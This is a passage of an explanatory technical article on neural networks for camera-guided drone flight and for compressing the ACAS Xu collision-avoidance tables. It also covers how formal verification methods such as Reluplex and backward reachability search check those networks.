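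Sadeghi and Levine also tested whether random textures were better than realistic ones. They trained several networks to find free space and compared them on 620 real images, many from a building for which they also had a realistic 3D model. The network trained on random textures did better than the one trained on that model. This is good evidence that variety matters more than realism for recognising free space, but the test was open-loop, meaning the networks were not controlling a drone. Gandhi and colleagues were sceptical about how well such training would generalise, since most of the real flights were in fairly empty corridors.

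### Data from cars and bicycles

Crashing drones or testing half-trained networks in flight is unacceptable on a busy street, so Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained *DroNet* on data from cars and a bicycle. For steering, they took about 70,000 images with steering angles from a public collection of car recordings. For collisions, they rode a bicycle towards cars, pedestrians and other obstacles, stopped just before reaching them, and labelled the 32,000 images by hand as near or far.

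From one greyscale image, their network estimated a steering angle and the probability p of a collision. The probability set the drone's speed:

v_new = 0.3 × v_old + 0.7 × (1 − p) × v_max

If the drone is flying at full speed and p jumps from 0 to 1, the commanded speed falls to 30% of full speed at the next image, then to 9%, then to 2.7%. These three steps take 0.15 seconds at the network's 20 images per second, although the drone itself needs longer to slow down. Loquercio and colleagues chose this network over one with 80 times as many parameters, which was slightly more accurate on recordings (96.6% against 95.4% for collisions) but processed only 7 images per second.

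On a street with two curves, the drone steered by DroNet flew an average of 245 metres before stopping or colliding. Gandhi and colleagues' collision-only steering method, retrained on the bicycle images, averaged 75 metres. It often had trouble in open spaces and at junctions, where the car data gave DroNet a definite direction. In an indoor corridor, Gandhi and colleagues' method did better, averaging 31 metres to DroNet's 27.

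DroNet also worked 5 metres above the ground, though its training images came from about 1.5 metres. It failed in a forest without a visible path. Loquercio and colleagues found that its steering depended mainly on line-like patterns, such as the edges of a road or corridor, which don't mark a safe route among trees. The network also could not be given a destination, and at junctions it usually took a random direction.

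### A teacher that sees the whole map

DroNet flew slowly and in a horizontal plane. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, 2021) wanted a drone that could dodge trees at up to 10 metres per second, which is too fast for a person to label good manoeuvres. They instead trained a student network to imitate an expert, a planning program in a simulator that had a complete 3D map, the drone's exact position and as much time as it needed. The student received only a depth image, the drone's speed and tilt, and the desired direction. Researchers call this privileged learning, because the teacher has information the student never gets.

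For each situation, the expert tried about 50,000 paths covering the next second. It scored them by how close they came to obstacles and how far they strayed from a collision-free route, and kept the best three. Because the paths were short, the reason for a manoeuvre was more likely to be visible in the student's own image.

The student produced three paths because there are often several good ways past an obstacle. If half of the expert's paths pass a tree two metres to the left and half pass it two metres to the right, the average path would hit the tree. Training therefore compared each expert path mainly with the closest of the student's three paths, which received a weight of 0.95, while the other two received 0.025 each. In flight, the network also estimated each path's collision risk, and a conventional controller followed one of the safest.

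Loquercio and colleagues used DAgger, which is far easier when the expert is a program rather than a human, who would tire. At first the drone followed a safe route. The student network could then steer as long as the drone stayed within a set distance of that route. This distance grew by 25 centimetres after every 30 simulated environments, up to 6 metres. The expert labelled about 90,000 situations.

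Loquercio and colleagues trained on depth images, which contain no colour, rather than randomising colours as Sadeghi and Levine had. They calculated the depth images from two simulated cameras in much the same way as a real depth sensor does, so the images had similar gaps and noise. The results were much worse when they trained on colour images.

The drone flew in forests, on snowy slopes and through ruins that it had not seen in training. A flight counted as successful if the drone came within 5 metres of its goal without crashing.

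| Test | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real forests and snowy slopes | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Real buildings, ruins and other structures | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not flown |
| Simulated pole, exact depth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The 80% success rate comes from 8 successful flights out of 10, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 97%. The courses were also short, typically 40 metres. A drone with an 80% chance of completing each 40-metre stretch would complete a kilometre about once in 250 attempts.

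Both failures at 7 metres per second happened because the drone was rotating quickly and obstacles came into view too late. At 10 metres per second, most failures were near openings less than a metre wide, where one wrong action was enough to cause a failure. Air resistance, falling battery voltage and blurred images also made the real drone differ more from the simulated one. Delay contributed too, because the onboard computer needed 42 milliseconds to turn an image into a path, and the drone travelled 42 centimetres in that time. The pole test shows that even exact distance measurements would not have prevented all failures.

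The teacher also contributed to the problem. At 10 metres per second, it often found no safe path even with the full map, so the student had few good examples to copy.

The network flew through a gap 80 centimetres wide in all six attempts, while a commercial drone failed in all three of its attempts. The comparison was not fair, because Loquercio and colleagues had given the network extra training on simulated walls with gaps, and the commercial drone was following a person at a speed they could not set. In two of its three failures it stopped in front of the gap, which is often the right behaviour for a commercial drone.

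### Training through the physics

In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained their network without a teacher. They wrote the drone's motion as formulas that a program can differentiate, so backpropagation can continue past the network's output, through the simulated flight, and calculate directly how each weight affected the distance to a tree several steps later. Standard reinforcement learning has to estimate from many flights which changes to the network would help, and it needed about ten times as many samples.

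Training minimised a weighted sum:

L = L_v + 2L_c + 0.01L_a + 0.001L_j

L_v measures the difference from the desired velocity, L_c the danger of a collision, L_a the acceleration and L_j how abruptly the acceleration changes. One part of L_c applies only when the drone is less than a metre from an obstacle and moving towards it. This part equals the speed of approach times (1 − gap)², with the gap in metres. Half a metre from a tree, a drone approaching at 4 metres per second gets a penalty of 1, and one approaching at 1 metre per second gets 0.25.

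The simulator modeled the drone as a single moving point with air resistance and a delayed response to commands. Its only obstacles were flat planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders. On the real drone, a conventional inner control loop carried out the network's commands, so the network did not need a detailed model of the motors.

In long simulated flights, distant obstacles had too much influence on the corrections to early commands. If the first command accelerates the drone by an extra 1 metre per second squared for one step of 1/15 of a second, the drone is 7 centimetres further along after one second and 67 centimetres after ten. An obstacle ten seconds ahead would therefore affect the correction to that command about ten times as strongly as one a second ahead, even though it may not be visible to the camera yet. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the influence by e^(−αΔt) for each step of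 length Δt it passed back through. If α were 1 per second, the influence of an obstacle ten seconds ahead would shrink by a factor of about 22,000, and that of one a second ahead by only 2.7.

They report speeds of up to 20 metres per second in real forests, and a 90% success rate in complex environments where the best earlier method reached 60%. The network ran on a $21 computer. They describe the speed as double that of Loquercio and colleagues' drone, but that drone's 10 metres per second was an average over the flight, while 20 may be a peak. They also used the method to train groups of drones. Six drones flew through gates without communicating, and waited for and followed one another although nothing in the training formula rewarded cooperation.

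The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and other researchers have since used the approach. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) applies differentiable simulation to flight through gaps and cites related work from 2025 and 2026 on drone racing and on avoiding obstacles with a single camera.

### Military funding and evidence from war

Armed forces have an interest in drones that can navigate by camera. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work of both Ross and Gandhi, and Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, helped fund the 2021 high-speed flights. This funding is not evidence that any military drone uses these networks. The drones flew in parks, forests, corridors and empty buildings, where nobody was jamming their signals or trying to shoot them down.

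The published success rates from civilian tests do not show how well learned guidance works in current wars. Showing that it works there would require at least a definition of success and the number of flights, including failures. It would also require separating what the network did from what a pilot or an older image-tracking program did. These details matter because success rates can vary with flight conditions. In the civilian tests, the same network completed every forest flight at 5 metres per second but only 60% at 10.

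## Collision avoidance rules compressed into a network, since 2016

The camera-guided drones learned from recordings and simulated flights that covered only a fraction of the situations they might meet. Networks for collision avoidance had a far more complete set of answers to copy. Engineers had already computed what an aircraft should do in each of 120 million situations, but storing the answers took too much memory.

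An airborne collision avoidance system is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS, the established system on airliners, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will be closest, and tells the pilot to climb or descend if the time and distance fall below set limits. Pilots must follow these advisories even if they contradict a controller's instructions. The system must also avoid needless alerts, which were so frequent in warning systems of the 1960s and 1970s that the systems were hard to use, according to Perotto's *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (2024).

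### A score for every situation

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successors, the ACAS X family, they specified what the system should avoid and had a program calculate the rules. The program models an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has states (here, possible encounter situations), actions (the advisories), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the previous advisory for the program to penalise a sudden change from left to right.

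Parts of ACAS X are not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built simplified open-source versions in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Their reward penalises near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also penalises every alert, every reversal of direction, and giving the all-clear while the aircraft are still on a collision course. In their model of turning flight, each aircraft turns at an average rate with probability one half, or at each of two extreme rates with probability one quarter. With two aircraft, each advisory can so lead to nine situations one second later.

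The program calculates a score Q for each advisory a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching state s′, and the last term is the score of the best advisory in that state. As in reinforcement learning, γ makes later rewards count for less. All scores start at zero, and the program repeats the calculation until they stop changing. With each repetition, the penalty for a collision spreads back from the final second to earlier and earlier states. This method, called dynamic programming, needs no trial and error because the engineers supply the probabilities, but if they misjudge how pilots or intruders behave, the scores will be wrong.

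Suppose the system loses 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 2 in 1,000 when flying straight and 0.2 in 1,000 when turning, flying straight scores −2 and turning scores −1.2, so the system advises a turn. If both risks are a quarter as large, flying straight scores −0.5 and turning scores −1.05, so the system gives no alert.

### 600 million numbers

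ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. The networks replace only the table for turns, which has five scores for each state, one for each advisory from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. With 120 million states, the table holds 600 million scores, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. The engineers had already made it 180 times smaller by removing states in regions where the scores varied smoothly.

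Modern computers can easily store 2.4 gigabytes, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* estimates that a version smaller than 120 megabytes would fit on existing certified hardware.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), tried two ways of shrinking the table. The first, called origami, used symmetries, such as the one between left and right turns, to store similar parts of the table only once. Its most accurate version took 813 megabytes, and even its smallest, at 173 megabytes, was too large. The second was a decision tree, which sorts states into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. It could fit within 100 megabytes, but it chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states.

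The other method was a neural network with seven inputs, one for each variable describing the encounter, and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2% of states.

### Why the order matters more than the scores

Julian and colleagues found that training with ordinary squared error gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because the two best advisories often have nearly the same score.

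For example, suppose the table scores a strong left turn at −1.0 and a weak left turn at −1.2. One network outputs −1.15 and −1.05, and another outputs −0.85 and −1.35. Both are off by 0.15 on each score, so their squared errors are identical, but only the first network ranks the weak turn above the strong one.

The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the order. Julian and Kochenderfer give a later version of the formula, where e is the network's score minus the table's:

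| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Best advisory scored too high, or another scored too low | e² |
| Another advisory scored too high | 40 × (e² + \|e\|) |
| Best advisory scored too low | 160 × (e² + \|e\|) |

The factor for the best advisory is four times as large because there are four other advisories for every best one. In the example, the network that keeps the order gets a total penalty of 0.045, and the one that reverses it gets 34.5.

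Trained with ordinary squared error, the 2016 network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%. The overall agreement of 98% is higher because the table advises no turn in most states, which are easier to get right.

A network trained only to pick the best advisory would keep the order too, but the system also needs the scores because its sensors are imprecise. It weights the scores for each possible position of the other aircraft by that position's probability and adds the results. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is somewhere harmless, where flying straight scores 0 and turning scores −1, and a 30% chance that it is somewhere dangerous, where flying straight scores −100 and turning scores −1. The totals are −30 for flying straight and −1 for turning, so the aircraft should turn even though the more likely position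 requires no action.

### One large network, then 45 small ones

Julian and colleagues tested the large network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. Near collisions fell from 1.55 per 10,000 encounters with the table to 1.27 with the network. Alerts fell from 55.5% of encounters to 53.1%, and reversals from 0.74% to 0.69%.

A network can do better than the table it copies because its scores change smoothly between the table's states. In flight, the situation rarely matches one of those states exactly, so a system using the table picks the nearest one, and its advice changes abruptly from one state to the next. In one simulated encounter, the smoother scores led the network to alert slightly earlier and avoid a near collision that the table did not. However, the comparison was with the thinned-out table, so it does not show that the network would beat the original. Julian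 and colleagues also caution that most of their encounters were near misses. Earlier alerts could become a nuisance in ordinary traffic, where most aircraft would have passed safely anyway.

The large network was also about 50 times slower than the table. It took only 0.6 milliseconds per calculation on a modern computer, but avionics computers are much slower. The system may need hundreds of calculations every second, because there can be up to 30 other aircraft nearby, each with several possible positions. Removing the network's weakest connections did not help enough, because its errors had doubled by the time 60% of them were gone.

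*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* solved the speed problem with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network has to run for any given state, and it needs only five inputs because the other two variables determine which network to use. This was 3% faster than a table lookup.

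The small networks in the paper have six hidden layers of 45 units each. A widely used public set has 50 units per layer, and its size is easy to work out:

- From the inputs to the first hidden layer, there are 5 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 300 parameters.
- Between hidden layers, there are five sets of 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants, or 12,750 parameters.
- From the last hidden layer to the outputs, there are 50 × 5 weights and 5 constants, or 255 parameters.

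That makes 13,305 parameters per network and about 599,000 for all 45, which again take up 2.4 megabytes.

### Two problems that the simulations exposed

The first set of small networks was less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, which used a revised table, near collisions rose by 25%. The researchers found two causes.

A small network has difficulty reproducing a sudden jump in the table's scores because its output is continuous. After a turn advisory, the table penalises "clear of conflict" if the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on. Suppose the other aircraft is 10,000 feet ahead and 3,900 feet to one side, and the gap ahead closes at 400 feet per second. The two will pass 3,900 feet apart in 25 seconds, so the penalty applies, but it would not if the other aircraft were 200 feet further to the side. Fitting this jump made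 the network's scores worse elsewhere too, so the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a short formula to add it to the network's output.

The other cause was the asymmetric loss, which made the networks exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the rest. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores during flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and these adjustments were often too small to change the choice. The researchers solved this by applying the adjustments to the table before deciding which advisory counted as best during training.

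| System | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Alerts interrupted by an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| With the penalty handled separately | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Also trained with the adjustments | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, but the difference may well be due to chance. It would be about 21 in 10 million encounters if every encounter counted equally. The networks reversed their advice somewhat more often, which could confuse a pilot. These results are good evidence that the networks performed about as well as the table in this simulation. Copying the table's scores closely was not enough. With the penalty added back, the networks' advisories already matched the table's well on the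 researchers' plots, but the networks still produced too many reversals when the full system ran.

Even 10 million encounters leave many situations untested. The public networks have therefore become a common test case for programs that try to prove what a neural network will do.

### What the standard contains

Julian and Kochenderfer describe the public networks as prototypes trained on an early version of the ACAS Xu table. The networks are not the software that the ACAS Xu standard specifies. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) calls the 45 networks an alternative to the standards committee's controller, which uses tables.

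RTCA, a US standards organisation, published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020 as DO-386, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, published it as ED-275. The EUROCAE version, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), runs to 1,810 pages. According to its published summary, it prescribes the algorithms as program code and includes a suite of tests with expected results. The summary mentions a way to rescale the tables but no neural networks. A network that disagrees with the table in even a few percent of states would presumably fail some of the standard's tests.

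According to Perotto, the standard's table for turns covers 39 distances, 12 speeds for each aircraft, 41 values for each of two angles, 10 times until loss of vertical separation and 5 previous advisories. These combine to give 472,024,800 states, about four times as many as in the table that the networks copied. At two bytes per score, the table would take up 4.7 gigabytes; Pagetti (2023) gives 4 gigabytes. So the final standard still had the memory problem that the networks were meant to solve.

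Small drones have even less room for such tables. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks for ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, and reduced a table of about 2 gigabytes to 792 kilobytes. The networks' advisory matched the table's in 94.4% of states. These networks, too, came from an early prototype. At the time, engineers had flight-tested the version with tables, but the version with networks was only planned.

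ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advisories. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes it as the only ACAS X version shown to be equivalent to the current TCAS logic in European airspace. FlightGlobal reports that airlines will not have to install it. Bianco's 2026 opinion article *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* claims that the versions now on aircraft use neural networks to compress their tables, but cites no source. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a design in which engineers load a table of costs directly into the avionics. ACAS Xa also needs a network less, because its tables are much smaller and ordinary compression had already made an earlier version of them fit.

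## Checking the collision avoidance networks by proof, since 2017

In 10 million simulated encounters, the 45 small networks for ACAS Xu were about as safe as the table they copied. This result does not rule out a rare but disastrous advisory. If a certain mistake never occurs in 10 million random encounters, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million (at 95% confidence). That limit applies only to the mix of traffic that the simulation generates. Even if a network were tested on a regular grid with 100 values for each of its five inputs, or 10 billion combinations, it could still give a bad answer between the grid points.

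Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that fall between test points.

### A property written as inequalities

Katz and colleagues, who included Julian and Kochenderfer, wrote ten such properties for the networks in *Reluplex*. One of them is that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They defined that situation as

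1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the other aircraft in radians, ψ is its heading relative to one's own (3.14 would be exactly opposite), and the speeds are in feet per second. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, so the required output is

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

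To prove the property, a program looks for a counterexample, which is an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" scores at least as low as each of the four turns. If no such input exists, the property holds.

### On, off, and 2³⁰⁰ cases

Each of the 300 hidden units in an ACAS Xu network is a ReLU (rectified linear unit). It adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. If the state of every unit were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and the standard simplex method could search for a counterexample quickly. But 300 units can have as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

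Katz and colleagues' solver, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method to work without fixing every unit's state in advance. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, then corrects these inconsistencies one at a time.

A network with one input x and two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand. The sums going into the units are s₁ = x and s₂ = −x. Their outputs are h₁ = max(0, s₁) and h₂ = max(0, s₂), and the network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex starts with every value at zero and proceeds roughly as follows:

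1. The output y is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals h₁ + h₂, so it raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit outputs 0.5 but its sum is still 0, so the solver raises s₁ to 0.5.
4. Since s₁ = x, it sets x to 0.5. This makes s₂ equal to −0.5, for which h₂ = 0 is already correct.

Everything now fits, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and the solver never had to consider the units' on and off states separately.

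Proving that something is impossible can be harder. Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and the solver must determine whether y can reach 1.2. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, which only shows that y is at most 2, so the solver has to split the problem into cases. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so it cannot reach 1.2. The solver needs two cases instead of four because the first unit's state also determines the second's.

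Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In the large networks too, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units determined the rest. But they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

Reluplex was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The best of the other solvers answered three.

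### What Reluplex proved

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | True | 8 hours |
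| Slower aircraft ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | True | 3 hours |
| Nearby aircraft approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| Aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | True | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | False | 11 hours |
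| Nearby aircraft after a weak right: strong left | 1 | True | 28 hours |
| Distant aircraft after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | True | 6 hours |

The single-network property that Reluplex could not settle covers every distance, direction and speed that its network accepts. Few units are always on or always off over such a wide range, so the solver has to split many more cases.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures of one false property were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. The property was a poor description of what the designers wanted. The failure of the other property was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

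### Faster solvers

The results above took about 244 hours in total, not counting attempts that gave no answer. Entrants in an annual competition now get six hours for 186 problems built from the 45 networks and ten properties, or just under two minutes per problem on average. These are limits, not measured solving times, but they show how much faster solvers are now expected to be.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 solvers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the values in a network and splits the problem when the limits are too loose, as in the second question worked by hand. It runs many of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. The competition also includes problems about an image network with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as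 an ACAS Xu network.

A team at Stony Brook University created vibecheck, the solver in second place, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This makes it important to check solvers' answers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and subtract 150 for a wrong one. When solvers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. This rule would not reveal the mistake if every solver wrongly reported that a property held.

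### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Reluplex proved the property about an approaching aircraft for all 42 networks to which it applied. However, two aircraft flying towards each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close a gap of 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near collision. A network could therefore satisfy this property and still fail to prevent a near collision in every such encounter.

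To prove that an encounter ends safely, the proof has to follow the aircraft and the network together in closed loop. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for their simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They divided all possible encounters into small boxes, called cells. For each cell, a solver named ReluVal worked out every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. The procedure then ran as follows:

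1. Mark all cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate the limits of where the aircraft could be one second later.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps these limits.
4. Repeat until a near collision is possible or the set of marked cells stops changing.

For example, suppose one aircraft is descending at 0 to 2 feet per second and another is flying level 300 to 320 feet above it. After an advisory to descend, the lower aircraft accelerates downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later the gap is between 300 + 0 + 6.1 = 306.1 feet and 320 + 2 + 6.1 = 328.1 feet. If the cells are 20 feet high, the program marks everything from 300 to 340 feet. The marked region is larger than the real one, so if it never includes a near collision, the real system can't have one either. If it does include one, the near collision may be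 only in the extra space, where the real system never goes.

VerticalCAS passed this test. When the aircraft lost horizontal separation, they were at least 390 feet apart vertically. The result also held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. In this test, the other aircraft always flew level.

HorizontalCAS was harder to prove safe. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, used 74 million cells, and needed 227 processor-hours to find the possible advisories. They proved that the two aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder flew straight and the aircraft using HorizontalCAS turned at exactly the expected rate. The proof failed when they let the turn rates vary slightly. They then retrained the networks on a table with a smaller penalty for alerts. The new networks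 gave more alerts, and the proof held even when turn rates differed from the expected ones by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

The tables allow for much more varied flying than these proofs do, because dynamic programming can accept a small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts. A proof has to rule out every collision that its assumptions allow, however unlikely, and no controller can always avoid a pilot who is trying to collide and whose aircraft is at least as fast and agile.

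### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the 45 public networks across their whole range of speeds. They made several assumptions, most of them favourable to the networks:

- The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.
- One's own aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
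- All measurements are perfect.
- "Clear of conflict" means flying straight on.
- A near collision counts only if it occurs at one of the once-per-second checks.

Researchers started from near collisions and worked backwards. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. All encounters that round to the same grid point then get the same advisory, so the network only has to be run once for each point. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there were 1,267,200 groups of near collisions to examine.

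For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for a given advisory to lead to that group. It kept only the positions in which the network would have given that advisory, and repeated the step from those positions. If no positions remained, that group of collisions could not happen. If the search reached a point more than 60,760 feet away, where the networks are not yet active, it had found a complete encounter that ended in a near collision.

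Rounding could have caused such an encounter, so Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay produced no collision, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually ends with either a collision in the original system or a proof that the rounded system is safe.

They found collisions in the original system, usually within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft controlled by the networks flew at 114 feet per second, and another approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second. On their starting courses, the two would have passed about 4,250 feet apart. The networks turned the slower aircraft right and kept it turning for almost a minute, which brought it back into the other's path and reduced the distance between them to 254 feet.

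In another encounter, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but the two aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented this. In a third encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before a near collision. When the advisory switched, the other aircraft was passing directly behind, so its measured direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of a scale.

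Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the speed of the system's own aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. This proof does not cover the original networks, which can give different advisories between the grid points. It would cover a real system that included the rounding, and Bak and Tran suggest that such a design could be easier to certify. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a marginal near collision in the original system, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

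They also ran 150 million random simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with their altitudes converging. Near collisions occurred about 17 times per 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, but only about 0.07 times with converging altitudes, so a batch of 1.5 million converging encounters would miss the problem about 93% of the time. None of the simulated encounters came close to the 964 feet per second case. The fastest own aircraft in a near collision with converging altitudes flew at 343 feet per second.

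### What the collisions imply about ACAS Xu

These results show that the early prototype could cause a near collision even with perfect sensors and a pilot who followed its advisories. Earlier simulations with noisy sensors could not separate faults in the advisories from the effects of bad measurements. The encounter from behind also shows a weakness in the usual measure of success, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total and still cause some near collisions that would not have happened without it.

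The results do not show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the standard specifies tables and the public networks copy an early version of them. The results also can't show whether compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table, which might give the same bad advice. They also left out the adjustments the full system makes to the scores during flight.

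These collisions do not give a realistic accident rate either. The simulations drew speeds evenly from the whole permitted range, but a drone flying at 114 feet per second will rarely meet an aircraft travelling at close to the speed of sound. The designers still trained the networks for a range that includes such encounters, so the prototype is not safe throughout that range.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

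Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round their results. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting first gives 1. Two computers that add up a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores. If the two best advisories are almost tied, the difference can change the network's choice.

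The solver's arithmetic can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

The competition has faced the same issue. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so one solver could prove a property while another "disproved" a slightly looser version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers ran every counterexample on fixed versions of the software. If the output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the solver still got its points, but its answer could not overturn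 another solver's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem by running the network instead of reasoning about its formula, but their result still depends on the aircraft's computer rounding the same way theirs does. A more general solution is to prove each property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but this requires working out how large that error can be on the actual avionics computer.

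### Late pilots and wrong measurements

Julian and Kochenderfer also tested what happens when the pilot follows an advisory up to three seconds late, and found that VerticalCAS was no longer provably safe. Suppose the other aircraft is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft passes above the other one, and the network now advises a climb. If the pilot has started to descend by then, the aircraft can pass back below the other one, and the network advises a descent again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that allowed at most one reversal, and the proof succeeded again.

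They had less success with sensor errors. When they let the measured position in HorizontalCAS be off by up to 5% of the distance, the advisory calculations took about 100 times as long. In many cells the network could now advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the proof had to allow for endless reversals that led to a near collision. They suggested limiting reversals here too, but did not show that this would work.

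A small error in the inputs can change a network's advisory. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network for this in five situations. When they allowed the largest input changes they tried, they found ones that altered the advisory in two of the five.

### Keeping part of the table

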